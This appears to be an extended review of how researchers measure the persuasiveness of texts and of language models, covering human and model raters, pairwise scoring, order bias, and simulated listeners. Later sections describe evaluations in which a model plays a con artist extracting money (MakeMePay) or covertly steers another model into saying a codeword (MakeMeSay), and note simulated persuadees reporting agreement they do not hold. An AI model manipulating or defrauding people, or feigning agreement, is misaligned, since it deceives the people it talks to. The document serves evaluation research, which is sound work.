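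Some of the larger models agreed with individual raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did consistently worse. Sternlicht and colleagues also averaged the scores for speeches from each of eight sources, such as the expert debaters and GPT-2, a language model from 2019. For five of the strongest models, these averages correlated with the human raters' averages at between 0.85 and 0.92.

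The scores themselves were often far from the human ones. Qwen-2.5-72B gave the expert debaters an average of about 4, as people did, but gave the GPT-2 speeches about 1.5, almost two points below the human average. Its scores therefore greatly exaggerated the difference between the two groups, putting them about 2.5 points apart when people put them less than one point apart.

This is good evidence that models can rank speeches by perceived quality. But the speeches ranged from GPT-2's output to the work of expert debaters, and telling those apart is easier than most uses of such scores, such as choosing between two drafts by the same campaign. The raters also judged whether a speech was a good opening, which it could be without changing anyone's mind about the topic.

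Sternlicht and colleagues then had five strong models rate 152 new speeches by GPT-4.1, and all five rated these above the speeches by human experts. The study had no human ratings of the new speeches to check this against. The GPT-4.1 speeches had tidy paragraphs, three arguments and a summary, while the experts' speeches were transcripts of people talking. Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that the models may have given higher ratings for style. If so, the ratings would be weak evidence of which speeches a live audience would prefer.

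### Rating a text strategy by strategy

Researchers have tried to improve on a single overall rating by giving the model a rubric. The rubric in *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues, 2026) covers six strategies: attacking someone's reputation, distraction, manipulative wording, simplification, justification, and direct calls to act or think in a certain way.

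For each of six strategies, the model receives a definition, the message and the post that the message answers. It writes an analysis of the message's strengths and weaknesses and whether the message uses the strategy. In a second prompt, the model receives this analysis and gives a score from 1 to 10. Labruna and colleagues either average the six scores or feed them into a small neural network, along with their average, variance and entropy (a measure of how evenly the scores are spread).

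The second prompt has the model rate how persuasive the message is, not how strongly it uses the strategy. So the score labelled "distraction" is an overall rating that the model gives after reasoning about distraction, and a message with no distraction in it can still get a 7. The results fit this reading. With all five models tested, replies that had won a delta scored higher than losing replies on all six strategies, including attacks on reputation, by an average of 0.1 to 0.5 points.

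The rubric also depends on its authors' choices. Its six categories come from research on persuasion techniques in news and memes, and most of them describe ways to argue badly. Someone who thought personal stories or respectful treatment change people's minds would have written a different list, which could have given the same message a different score.

Labruna and colleagues tested the method on 807 pairs of winning and losing replies from ChangeMyView. The models scored each reply separately, and the reply with the higher score counted as the predicted winner. Guessing would be right half the time.

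| What produced the score | Correct predictions across five models |
|---|---|
| Rating from the reply alone | 54–57% |
| Rating from the reply and the original post | 59–62% |
| Average of the six strategy scores, with the original post | 61–63% |
| Neural network using the six strategy scores | 61–65% |

The original post helped every model. It contains the persuadee's opinion and the reasons for it, which a text by itself lacks. The benefit of the strategies is less certain. With 807 pairs, each percentage has a margin of error of about 3 points, and one of the five models did slightly better with a plain rating of the reply and post than with the average of its strategy scores. As a control, Labruna and colleagues had four of the models give six ratings after equally long prompts that mentioned no strategies. Averaging those ratings gave 58 to 61 per cent, so the strategies probably add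 something beyond the length of the prompts.

Labruna and colleagues' results on Anthropic's data look much stronger. Their neural network predicted each reader's final rating with an *R*² of 0.81, but its inputs included the reader's first rating as well as the strategy scores. Someone who starts at 2 will usually finish closer to 2 than to 6, so the first rating alone would explain much of the variation in the final ones. They don't compare the network with a baseline that repeats the first rating, so we can't tell from the 0.81 how much the strategy scores contributed.

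The third dataset, Persuasion for Good, consists of conversations in which one person asks another to donate to charity. The network had to predict the donation from the persuader's side of the conversation. Its *R*² was −0.19, so predicting the average donation every time would have been more accurate. Its root mean squared error was $4.63, compared with $98 to $156 for models asked directly for the amount, but those models had guessed sums that were far too large.

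### The case for using the scores anyway

Someone could accept all of this and still find the scores useful. A campaign with 200 drafts for the same group of voters needs a cheap, repeatable way to rank them for that group, not an estimate of how each draft would affect people in general. Keeping the audience the same removes much of the problem with groups A and B.

The scores are cheap to produce. Running twelve prompts per draft costs far less than recruiting thousands of readers, and the Persuasion Index scores a text without calling a language model.

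Repeatability depends on the method. The index gives identical results every time, and Labruna and colleagues set their models to give the same output on every run. Barkar and colleagues used the models' default settings and ran each prompt three times. On a scale where 1 means perfect consistency, Mistral got 0.73 for the prompt they describe in detail, Llama 3 got 0.34 and GPT-4o-mini got 0.22.

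Training can be unstable too. When Gong and colleagues trained the language model RoBERTa on the UKPConvArg votes ten times, changing only the random seed, its accuracy ranged from 52 to 85 per cent.

Fixing the settings also doesn't make different models agree. Labruna and colleagues found that agreement between OpenAI's o3 and Llama 3.1 ranged from 0.10 to 0.15, depending on the strategy, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A campaign that changes models halfway through its 200 drafts would have to rescore the earlier ones with the new model.

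The claim about ranking similar texts has the weakest support. Rankings were most accurate for the debate speeches, which varied enormously in quality, and for votes on which argument was more convincing. The ChangeMyView pairs are closer to what the campaign needs, since the two replies in a pair share an audience and a topic. When the replies were rated without the original post, the higher-rated one won only 54 to 57 per cent of the time. Human ratings of campaign messages were about as accurate in O'Keefe's review, at 58 per cent, so a program might replace a panel of raters without much loss, but mainly because the panel isn't very accurate either.

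A score that picks the better text only slightly more often than chance can still be worth using. Suppose one of two drafts would raise support by 2 points more than the other. Compared with always using the weaker draft, tossing a coin gains the campaign 1 point on average, a perfect score gains 2, and a score that is right 57 per cent of the time gains 1.14. If that last score costs almost nothing, the campaign may as well take the extra 0.14 points, but it shouldn't cancel an experiment on real voters because of them.

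Averaging scores over many texts reduces random errors, but not a consistent bias toward long texts or neat paragraphs. This bias is especially risky when a developer compares two language models, because each model has a consistent style. With a thousand texts from each, the developer could become very confident in a score difference that comes only from formatting.

The campaign can most safely use a score to discard obviously bad drafts, since the results on debate speeches suggest that strong models can recognise them. It would still need voters to choose among the rest.

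## Comparing one text with another

Two readers can disagree about what a score of 7 means and still agree on which of two texts is better. Many researchers therefore now ask people or language models to choose between two texts instead of scoring each one.

Elaraby, Litman and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasiveness of Generated Free-Text Rationales in Subjective Decisions*, decided against scoring texts individually because their task was so subjective. Comparing texts also let them test different models defending the same choice, so a reader's own view of that choice affects how they judge both texts.

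The drawback is the number of comparisons. Comparing every pair of *n* texts takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, so a campaign with 200 drafts would need 19,900.

### Explanations of the same choice

In the original version of the Rationale test, Elaraby and colleagues had nine language models choose between two arguments and then write a short rationale for the choice. They kept only the pairs for which all nine models picked the same argument as human annotators. That left 30 of 400 pairs, probably easy cases in which one argument was plainly stronger. Dementaviciute and colleagues' version avoids this loss because the prompt names the argument the model must defend.

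Crowd workers compared 204 pairs of rationales, with three votes on each pair, and could call a tie. GPT-4 judged the same pairs and several thousand others. A rationale earned one point for each rival it beat and half a point for each tie. Elaraby and colleagues ranked the rationales for each choice by points and averaged each model's ranks. They left out two models that consistently failed to produce usable rationales.

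For the remaining seven models, GPT-4 and the crowd workers put 19 of the 21 pairs in the same order. Both ranked Llama-2-70B-chat first, so GPT-4 did not simply prefer its own writing. However, these rankings are based on averages, which are easier to agree on than single texts. In the later version of the test, the judge matched only 77 per cent of individual human verdicts.

The best rationales usually explained what was wrong with the other argument and tended to be longer. Among rationales of similar length, criticism of the other argument still went with a higher rank, but new information no longer did. Elaraby and colleagues then told Llama-2-7B-chat to write two sentences for its chosen argument and two against the other. The same model's average rank rose from 4.31 to 6.65, where higher is better. Only GPT-4 rated the new rationales, so nobody knows whether people would have found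 them more persuasive.

### Persuasive-Pairs

Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024), in *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, applied the same idea to persuasive language in general. They expected people to find it easier to pick the more persuasive of two texts than to agree on a scale. Their dataset, Persuasive-Pairs, has 2,697 pairs, each with a short English text and a language model's rewrite of it.

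The originals are 75 to 300 characters long and come from five sources: news containing propaganda techniques, clickbait tweets, ChangeMyView, requests for charity donations and US presidential debates. Pauli and colleagues chose texts that already showed some sign of persuasion, so that a rewrite could strengthen or weaken it. GPT-4 rewrote half of them, Llama 3 a third and Mixtral the rest. The researchers prompted the models to make the text more persuasive in half the cases and less persuasive in the other half, while keeping to about the original length.

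Three annotators then picked the text in each pair that used more persuasive language and said whether it did so marginally (1), moderately (2) or heavily (3). They couldn't call a tie. An answer is positive if the annotator picked the original and negative if they picked the rewrite, and the score for a pair is the average of the three answers. Answers of +2, −1 and −1 average to zero, so a score of zero can mean that the annotators disagreed rather than that the texts were equally persuasive.

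Annotators were instructed to look for an attempt to influence the reader, not to consider whether it worked on them. The scores therefore measure a narrow kind of perceived persuasiveness, mostly a matter of style. A bland sentence with a decisive fact could be rated less persuasive than an excited one with no facts.

The annotators agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Ordinary readers would probably agree less, because Pauli and colleagues selected annotators with arts or humanities degrees and screened their work. They replaced 15.9 per cent of the annotations because the annotator had failed checks or agreed too little with the others. The final data come from only 18 people, one of whom supplied roughly a quarter of the judgements.

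When the prompt asked for a less persuasive rewrite, the annotators usually agreed that the rewrite was less persuasive. They agreed less often when the prompt asked for a more persuasive one, and for ChangeMyView their choices showed no agreement with the prompt. A researcher therefore can't save money by using the prompt as the label.

### A program that scores pairs

Pauli and colleagues used the annotations to train DeBERTaV3-Large, a small language model by current standards, to predict the average score of a pair. On pairs left out of its training, the model's predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.845 with the annotators' scores, though it tended to underestimate the largest differences between texts. The difference in length alone had a correlation of 0.388.

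Pauli and colleagues checked how well the program handled unfamiliar material by leaving one of the five sources out of its training and testing it on that source. They did this for each source and for Mixtral's rewrites. The correlations were fairly close to those of programs that had trained on such material.

This is encouraging, but every "new" domain still consisted of short persuasive texts, and Mixtral was no more advanced than the models in the training data. The scorer has since been used on much newer models. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) applies it to explanations by GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and Dementaviciute and colleagues use it in their Rewrite Text test, which includes Claude Fable 5.1. The scorer was trained on human judgements of rewrites by three models from 2024 or earlier, so its accuracy on current models needs to be checked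 again.

Long texts are also a problem because the scorer was not trained on page-length arguments. In training, the two texts together were limited to 256 tokens, or roughly 190 words.

Length also affects the scores of short texts. Despite the instruction about length, the models tended to write a little more when asked to be persuasive and less when asked not to be. When Pauli and colleagues dropped that instruction for GPT-4, its rewrites scored as much more persuasive. They then compared models without a length limit, which favours models that write more. Some of that advantage may be fair, since a longer text has room for more appeals. Measuring how much comes from length alone would require human judgements of rewrites with matched lengths.

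In that comparison, five models rewrote the same set of about 200 texts. When the models were asked to make the texts more persuasive, the smallest, Mistral 7B, did significantly worse than the other four, but the scores showed no significant differences among those four. Developers who want to distinguish between strong models may need many more texts or a harder task.

### From comparisons to strengths

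A large set of comparisons is hard to read until someone turns it into a ranking. Elaraby and colleagues did this by adding up wins, which works well if every text meets every other. If it doesn't, a page that happened to meet weak rivals will look too good. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, corrects for this by estimating all the strengths together. If texts A and B have strengths *a* and *b*, then

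P(A beats B) = e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*))

A computer finds the strengths that make the observed results most likely. It doesn't need results for every pair, as long as chains of wins and losses connect all the texts.

The formula makes the odds that A beats B equal to e^(*a* − *b*). If A wins 75 per cent of the time, its odds are 75 to 25, or 3, so the gap *a* − *b* is ln 3, about 1.10. If B also beats C 75 per cent of the time, the gap between A and C is about 2.20, which gives odds of 9, so A should beat C 90 per cent of the time. A researcher can test that prediction. If C usually beats A, perhaps because C answers A's main point, then giving each text a single strength cannot account for all three results.

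The formula also shows why the scale has no zero point. Adding a constant *c* to every strength gives

e^(*a* + *c*) / (e^(*a* + *c*) + e^(*b* + *c*)) = e^*c* · e^*a* / (e^*c* · (e^*a* + e^*b*)) = e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*)

so every prediction stays the same. The three pages could have strengths of 1.10, 0 and −1.10, or of 101.10, 100 and 98.90. Software usually sets the average, or one chosen text, to zero, but only by convention.

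Even if none of the three pages changed any reader's support for the sugar tax, judges could still prefer the clear page to the clumsy one 75 per cent of the time, and the model would give the pages the same strengths as before. The same could happen if all three pages made readers slightly more hostile to the tax. The Persuasive-Pairs scale does have a meaningful zero, but it only means that a rewrite is as persuasive as its original, whatever effect the original had.

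These limits apply even when a program trained on comparisons scores a single text. For the UKPConvArg and IBM pairs, Gong and colleagues subtract one text's features from the other's and use logistic regression to predict the winner from the differences. This is in effect a Bradley–Terry model in which a text's strength is the weighted sum of its features. It can assign a strength to a text that has never been compared with another, but that strength is meaningful only relative to the strengths of other texts.

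A researcher could add a real zero by comparing the texts with others whose persuasive effects have been measured in experiments, including one with no effect. If the strengths rose steadily with the measured effects, the researcher could use them to make rough estimates of the remaining texts' effects. Otherwise, the judge would be responding to something other than persuasive effect.

### Which text comes first

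Language models often favour a text because of its position. Labruna and colleagues first showed their models both ChangeMyView replies at once and asked which was more persuasive. The models tended to pick the second reply regardless of content. Accuracy stayed close to chance even after the replies were paraphrased several times, so the researchers went back to scoring each reply separately.

The usual remedy for order bias is to judge each pair twice, reversing the order the second time. Elaraby and colleagues counted a pair as a tie if GPT-4 picked a different text after the swap. A judge that always picks the second text then produces only ties, which favour neither text but don't show which is more persuasive. Pauli and colleagues trained their scorer on both orders and averaged its two predictions after reversing the sign of one.

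Judging two texts in both orders and averaging the win rates treats them equally, but it can understate the difference between them. Suppose A would beat B 75 per cent of the time with an unbiased judge, and the actual judge's bias triples the odds of whichever text comes second. When A is second, its odds rise from 3 to 9 and it wins 90 per cent of the time. When A is first, its odds fall to 1 and it wins 50 per cent of the time. The average is 70 per cent, and a stronger bias would pull it closer to 50. Averaging the log odds instead (2.20 and 0) gives 1.10, which corresponds to the correct win rate of 75 per cent.

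The remedy doesn't touch other biases. A judge that prefers long or neatly formatted texts will prefer them in either position.

### Picking the text that changed minds

*Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell which of two arguments had persuaded people more. The study paired arguments for the same claim from Anthropic's data and had three models choose between them. Random guessing would be right half the time.

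| Model | All pairs | Pairs with labels more than one point apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 55.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.6% | 54.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 49.3% | 55.2% |

Some of the errors must come from the labels, because each averages only three readers. Suppose one argument really raises agreement by 0.6 points and another by 0.4, and individual readers' shifts have a standard deviation of 0.9. The better argument would then get the higher label only about 61 per cent of the time, so even a perfect judge would seem to do badly. But among pairs with labels more than a point apart, the better argument would have the higher label about 70 per cent of the time. If these invented figures are roughly right, noise in the labels explains part of the poor result but not all.

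Order bias may explain some of the rest. Bozdag and colleagues showed each pair in random order, so a bias towards one position wouldn't favour the better argument. The bias could still hide a model's ability to judge arguments, since a model that always chose the second one would score 50 per cent. Judging every pair in both orders would have shown how often the order changed the choice. But order bias can't be the whole explanation, because Labruna and colleagues avoided it by scoring replies separately and still got only 54 to 57 per cent. OpenAI's o3, a later model that reasons before it answers, scored 55.5 per cent.

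Training didn't help either. Bozdag and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write 10,000 pairs, each with an argument and a version meant to be more persuasive, and trained a smaller model to prefer the second version. The smaller model picked the argument that Anthropic's readers had found more persuasive 47 per cent of the time. It had learned to recognise the changes GPT-4o-mini makes when asked to be more persuasive, and these didn't predict which arguments had persuaded the readers.

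*Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) reported a much better result. The study used 833 political debates from debate.org, whose users had voted on which side made the more convincing arguments. GPT-4 had to answer "Pro", "Con" or "Tie", and matched the majority of voters in 60.5 per cent of debates. A single voter matched the majority in 60.7 per cent. GPT-3.5 matched it in 43 per cent and Llama 2 in 25 per cent.

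The gap between 55 and 60.5 per cent is larger than it looks, because random guessing among three answers is right a third of the time. GPT-4 covered about 41 per cent of the distance from guessing to a perfect score, while GPT-4o covered about 9 per cent on Anthropic's pairs. The 41 per cent figure may slightly overstate GPT-4's performance, since always giving the most common answer could beat random guessing.

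The models also had to predict different outcomes, since the debate votes record perceived persuasiveness and Anthropic's labels record stance changes. A whole debate gives a judge more evidence, such as an objection that one side never answers, while two competent 250-word arguments for the same claim may have almost the same effect.

GPT-4o's results suggest that a model's accuracy depends heavily on whether the labels record which text people found more convincing or which changed their minds more. GPT-4o matched 85.5 per cent of the UKPConvArg votes in Gong and colleagues' test, but only 54.6 per cent of the labels on Anthropic's pairs. The arguments differed too, so the type of label may not account for the whole gap. Still, a developer who uses a model to choose between texts has much better evidence that people will find the chosen text convincing than that it will change their minds.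 The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones may have narrowed the gap.

Rescala and colleagues also gave GPT-4 a voter's demographic details along with the debate, and asked which side that voter agreed with afterwards. It was right 44.4 per cent of the time, compared with 39.9 per cent for crowd workers. But it did almost as well, at 42.8 per cent, when guessing voters' opinions from before the debate without seeing any of the arguments. It could therefore get many of the later answers right by guessing what a voter already thought, without judging whether the debate had changed their mind.

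## Measuring the change in a simulated listener

Some tests have a language model play the persuadee and ask for its opinion before the persuasion starts.

The researcher picks a claim, such as that cities should tax sugary drinks, and asks the persuadee how much it agrees. A second model then argues for the claim, and the persuadee replies. When the conversation ends, the researcher asks the same question again and takes the difference between the two answers. The researcher therefore knows the persuadee's starting opinion and the intended direction of change, which a leaflet alone doesn't provide.

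### Persuade Me If You Can

Bozdag and colleagues chose this design for *Persuade Me if You Can* partly because models asked to pick the more persuasive of two arguments were right only about 55 per cent of the time. In their framework, the persuadee first gives its view of the claim and rates its agreement from 1 (completely oppose) to 5 (completely support). The persuader must then argue for the claim, whatever its own opinion.

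In the short version, which has three turns, the persuadee opens, the persuader sends one message, and the persuadee gives a final decision. The long version has nine turns, including four messages from the persuader, and the persuadee gives a new rating with every reply. If the persuadee's rating reaches 5 after an argument, the program skips to the final decision. For a given persuadee and claim, every persuader receives the same opening message and rating, so none gets an easier start.

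The score is the stance change divided by the room left to move. If *s*₀ is the first rating and *s*₁ the last, then

score = (*s*₁ − *s*₀) / (5 − *s*₀) if agreement rises or stays the same

score = (*s*₁ − *s*₀) / (*s*₀ − 1) if agreement falls

The second formula also covers a persuadee that starts at 5. Scores run from −1 to 1.

| First rating | Last rating | Points moved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
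| 2 | 4 | +2 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 5 | +1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 3 | −1 | −0.33 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | −1.00 |

Dividing by the room left on the scale deals with the ceiling, but it also lets a smaller movement score higher, which can change who wins. Suppose a persuadee starts at 2 on one claim and at 4 on another. Persuader A moves the persuadee from 2 to 4 on the first claim and not at all on the second, for an average score of 0.33. Persuader B moves the persuadee from 4 to 5 on the second claim and not at all on the first, and wins with an average of 0.50 despite producing half as much total movement.

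Random changes don't cancel out either. If half the persuadees that start at 4 go up a point and half go down a point, their average rating stays the same, but their average score is 0.33. For persuadees that start at 2, the same changes give an average score of −0.33. The opening ratings in this study clustered at 2 and 4, so the overall average depends partly on how many persuadees started at each. Bozdag and colleagues also publish the raw changes, which don't have this problem but are again limited by the ceiling of the scale.

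The test claims were 961 matters of opinion and 817 false answers to factual questions. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o were the most effective of the original persuaders, about 30 per cent ahead of Claude 3 Haiku. In a later round with more models, OpenAI's o4-mini was both the most effective persuader and the hardest to persuade. Most models also argued better for claims they agreed with, so a persuader's score depends partly on how many of the claims it agrees with.

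Persuaders had more effect with four messages than with one, though most had their largest effect with the first two. The persuaders ranked in much the same order in both cases, but the order of the persuadees changed. GPT-4o was the least persuaded by a single message but was persuaded more than GPT-4o-mini over four. On false claims, GPT-4o was over 50 per cent more resistant than Llama 3.3 70B.

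### A questionnaire about meat

A single rating captures little of an opinion. In *Simulating Persuasive Dialogues on Meat Reduction with Generative Agents*, Ahnert, Wurth and colleagues (2025) used questionnaires from psychology instead. Their persuadee played either a young, open-minded, high-income woman in a city, who should be easy to persuade to eat less meat, or an older, conservative, low-income man in the countryside, who should be hard to persuade.

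In each of the conversation's five rounds, the persuadee read the persuader's message, reflected on it and answered the questionnaire before replying. The questions covered its attitude to eating less meat, what it thought others expected, its control over its diet and its intentions. The program then removed the answers from the conversation so they couldn't influence later replies.

Ahnert and colleagues ran 200 conversations with each character. With Llama 3.3 70B, the man's intention to eat less meat fell at first, then began to rise after about three rounds. Ahnert and colleagues compare the fall to the backlash that persuasion can provoke in people.

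The fall is a problem for the version of this test that Dementaviciute and colleagues ran, which subtracts the answers after the first round from those after the last. By the end of the first round, the persuadee has already read one message. If that message lowers its intention from 3 to 2 and later messages bring it back to 3, the test records a one-point gain even though the persuader made no overall difference.

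The extra questions may also add less than they seem to, because attitude and intention had a correlation of 0.96, which would be unusually high in human data. Ahnert and colleagues suggest that the two extreme characters may explain this, since one tends to give high answers to every question and the other low answers.

### Payments, codewords and changed answers

Writing "5" costs a persuadee nothing. Some tests therefore ignore its stated opinion and look for an event in the conversation.

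In OpenAI's MakeMePay, the persuader plays a con artist and the persuadee has $100 that it can give away. Inspect Evals' *Make Me Pay*, a version of the test for models from any developer, records both how often the persuadee pays and the total paid. The two measures can rank persuaders differently. A persuader that gets $2 from every persuadee is paid 100 per cent of the time and averages $2, while one that gets $50 from every tenth persuadee is paid 10 per cent of the time and averages $5. Schmalbach's *GPT-4.5*, a blog post about OpenAI's results, reports that GPT-4.5 got a payment in 57 per cent of its attempts, but that the company's deep research system collected more money.

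The result also depends on the persuadee's instructions. Under the default instructions in Inspect Evals, the persuadee should be careful with money. Under the "guarded" instructions, it is warned that the other party will try to deceive it and must not pay for any reason. Under the "generous" instructions, its goal is to hand over the money as soon as possible, so a payment is hardly evidence of persuasion. Even with the default instructions, the money is imaginary, and a payment doesn't show whether the persuadee believed the story.

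MakeMeSay, also from OpenAI, gives the persuader a secret codeword. The persuader wins if the persuadee says the word first and can't identify it as the codeword. Inspect Evals' *MakeMeSay* reports a trial of 20 conversations in which GPT-4o won 35 per cent, close to the 30 per cent that OpenAI found in a much larger run. In another 15 per cent, the persuadee noticed the manipulation.

Nobody's opinion has to change in this game, so it measures persuasion only in the broad sense of getting someone to say something. The word may also come up by chance, especially if it is common. A better score would subtract how often the persuadee says the word in an ordinary chat about the same subject.

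A changed answer to a factual question is easier to interpret, as long as the tester has checked that the persuadee answered correctly beforehand. This measure can't be used for disputes without an answer key, and it misses any loss of confidence too small to change the answer. It also can't distinguish a persuadee that accepts a falsehood from one that only repeats what it has just read.

Simulated listeners can report a large change in their views but rarely act on it, so a persuader's apparent success can depend on which of the two is measured. In *Persuasion Games with Large Language Models* (Ramani, V and colleagues, 2024), models played customers talking to automated sales agents for credit cards, insurance and investments. When the customers had no particular mood, surveys before and after the conversations showed a 71 per cent positive shift in their views, but only 4 per cent of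 conversations ended in a purchase. In nearly half, the customer wanted more details.

### Persuasion or compliance

A simulated listener whose rating moves from 2 to 4 may only be going along with the other speaker. Ahnert and colleagues warn that conversational models are designed to be agreeable, so simulations may overstate how well persuasion would work on people.

Bozdag and colleagues tested whether their persuadees' ratings matched what the persuadees wrote. Twelve graduate students read 125 conversations and judged whether the persuadee agreed, disagreed or was neutral. Their judgements matched the ratings 76 per cent of the time. The persuadees also chose from a list of statements about the claim. On matters of opinion, the choice was on the same side as the final rating in 92 to 99 per cent of cases. On false claims, the two matched in 98 per cent of cases for GPT-4o-mini but only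 69 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B.

In one mismatch, Llama 3.3 70B reported complete support for the claim that swallowed watermelon seeds grow in your stomach. In its message, however, it only described the claim as a comic exaggeration that was useful for teaching people about nutrition, as long as the facts followed. The rating by itself would count as a total success for the persuader.

Sometimes the persuadee changed the persuader's mind instead. The two models then agreed about something other than the original claim, and the persuadee's rating rose. When the final question reminded it of the claim, the rating dropped. Bozdag and colleagues treat such drops as a sign of conformity. The final question therefore reveals some of these misleading increases, but only when the persuadee returns to its old view.

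The persuadees also answered multiple-choice questions about the false claims. Depending on the model, between 64 and 78 per cent both reported support for the claim and chose the false answer. These must be percentages of the persuadees that had reported support, because GPT-4o-mini was seldom persuaded of false claims and still got 78 per cent. If so, in 22 to 36 per cent of the reported conversions, the persuadee did not choose the false answer.

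Overall, the ratings fit the persuadees' other behaviour fairly well. These checks don't rule out compliance, because a persuadee that consistently went along with the persuader would pass all of them.

As a control, the researcher could put the same persuadee through a neutral chat of the same length and measure how far its rating drifts, which would take little compute. The drift could be large for some models. When Bozdag and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B for its opinion five more times without any persuasion, its average answer differed from its opening rating by 1.13 points on a typical claim. For Llama 3.3 70B, the difference was 0.31.

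However, a control group cannot show whether the change would last. Researchers can survey people again later, but they cannot follow up with an ordinary simulated listener in the same way, because its new opinion exists only while the conversation is in its prompt.

### The same persuasion on real people

Even if a model can sincerely change its mind, the change need not resemble a person's. In their survey of the field, Bozdag and colleagues warn that models may not respond to influence the way people do.

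A little evidence supports the simulation. Its ranking of three Claude models as persuaders matched the order that Anthropic had found with human readers, but a random ranking would match one time in six. Ahnert and colleagues also compared their simulated persuadees' average answers with averages from published studies of people, and most were close. That tests whether the persuadees' starting answers are roughly right, but those answers could still shift far too easily in response to an argument.

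Studies that try the same persuasion on real people and simulated listeners are more informative. In *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) tried to encourage greener behaviour in about 1,200 American adults and two simulated groups of similar size. One simulated group was given the real participants' traits, and the other had invented profiles. Some participants read a fixed text and others talked to a chatbot.

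Support for climate policies rose by only about 1.4 points out of 100 among real people who talked to a chatbot that didn't ask about them. It rose by 5.0 points among simulated copies of real people and by 10.1 points among simulated people with invented profiles. Copying real people therefore made the simulation more accurate, but the simulation still overstated the effect more than threefold.

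In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), 391 people in the UK gave their opinions on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, each on a five-point scale. They read three Reddit comments on each topic, then gave their opinions again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. Each person had a simulated twin with the same background, personality scores and starting opinions, which read the same comments.

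The table shows how far, on average, the twins' final opinions were from the real ones, and how well their rankings of the comments matched the real rankings. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relationship.

| Model playing the twins | Average error, in points | Correlation of comment rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
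| GPT-5.2 | 0.73 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.74 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.90 | −0.04 |

For five of the six models, the errors in the two directions roughly cancelled out, so the group's average opinion was about right. The individual changes were less realistic, because the twins changed their opinions more often than people did but by smaller amounts. The twins also could not predict which comments their human counterparts would find convincing. Perfect prediction was impossible because people disagreed with each other about the comments, but the twins' rankings were much more uniform than people's.

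Even the good result for averages depended on giving the twins a real person's starting opinion. When the models had to infer that opinion from background and personality, all six produced systematically wrong final opinions. In *Persuade Me if You Can*, the persuadee model gives its own opening rating, so the good result for averages provides little support for that framework.

A developer may not need a simulation to predict individual changes if it can identify which arguments work. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested this on ChangeMyView. Eight models, including GPT-5.5, played the original posters and read 3,016 pairs of replies, one reply at a time. One reply in each pair had earned a delta. The models reacted as the real poster had in 54 to 59 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Models that judged the arguments as outside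 observers did about as well, so having a model play the original poster seems to have helped very little.

How persuasive the replies looked depended heavily on which model played the listener. The error rates that Chen and colleagues report imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 84 per cent of the winning replies and 75 per cent of the losing ones. Those rates are more than twice as high as GLM-4.7's, which were about 38 and 27 per cent.

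Some of the models' disagreement with people must come from noise in the deltas. The models also knew nothing about the posters beyond what the posters had written. But noise doesn't easily explain why replies that brought in words absent from the original post did better with people and worse with the models. The models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility.

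Doudkin and colleagues report correlations that look much worse. They compared four strategies, including moral appeals and asking people to imagine their future selves. Across the strategies, the average opinions of real and simulated participants after the persuasion correlated at −0.91 for policy support and −0.89 for belief in climate change. With only four strategies, neither correlation is statistically significant. Both also compare final opinions rather than changes in opinion, and real participants' opinions changed so little that the strategies may not have differed in effect. The study is therefore very weak evidence that simulations rank strategies backwards, though it is good evidence that they exaggerate effects.

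### Choosing a different listener

If simulated persuadees differ this much, a persuader's score may depend on which one it is tested on. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) found in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* that the choice of persuadee changed how leading models ranked as persuaders.

Moore and colleagues had first recorded real people's agreement after every message from GPT-5. About half of the people barely moved, while the rest moved a lot early on and then drifted part of the way back. Language models simply told to play the persuadee didn't reproduce this pattern, so the researchers built a simulated persuadee with an explicit set of beliefs. For the claim that social media make people stupid, a related belief might be that short videos reduce attention spans. Each belief has a probability, and the beliefs are linked. The program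 splits a message into separate points, uses each one to raise or lower the relevant probabilities, and then has a language model write a reply that fits the result.

GPT-5.4 rated how human the conversations and belief changes looked. The new persuadee scored 81 out of 100, real people 80 and the plain simulation 65. This is promising, but a model's ratings are a poor substitute for predicting what people do, and a smaller version of GPT-5.4 had helped to run the new persuadee.

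Earlier research cited in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger models and reasoning models are harder to persuade. A developer who upgrades the persuadee between two tests could therefore see a persuader's score fall even though the persuader hasn't changed. Keeping the old persuadee avoids this, but new models are then tested on a listener that may be unusually easy to convince.

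### Tests that nobody should run on people

The best reply to all these objections is that some tests would be unethical to run on people, as Dementaviciute and colleagues point out. For example, researchers should not measure a model's skill at fraud by having it try to talk a lonely pensioner out of their savings.

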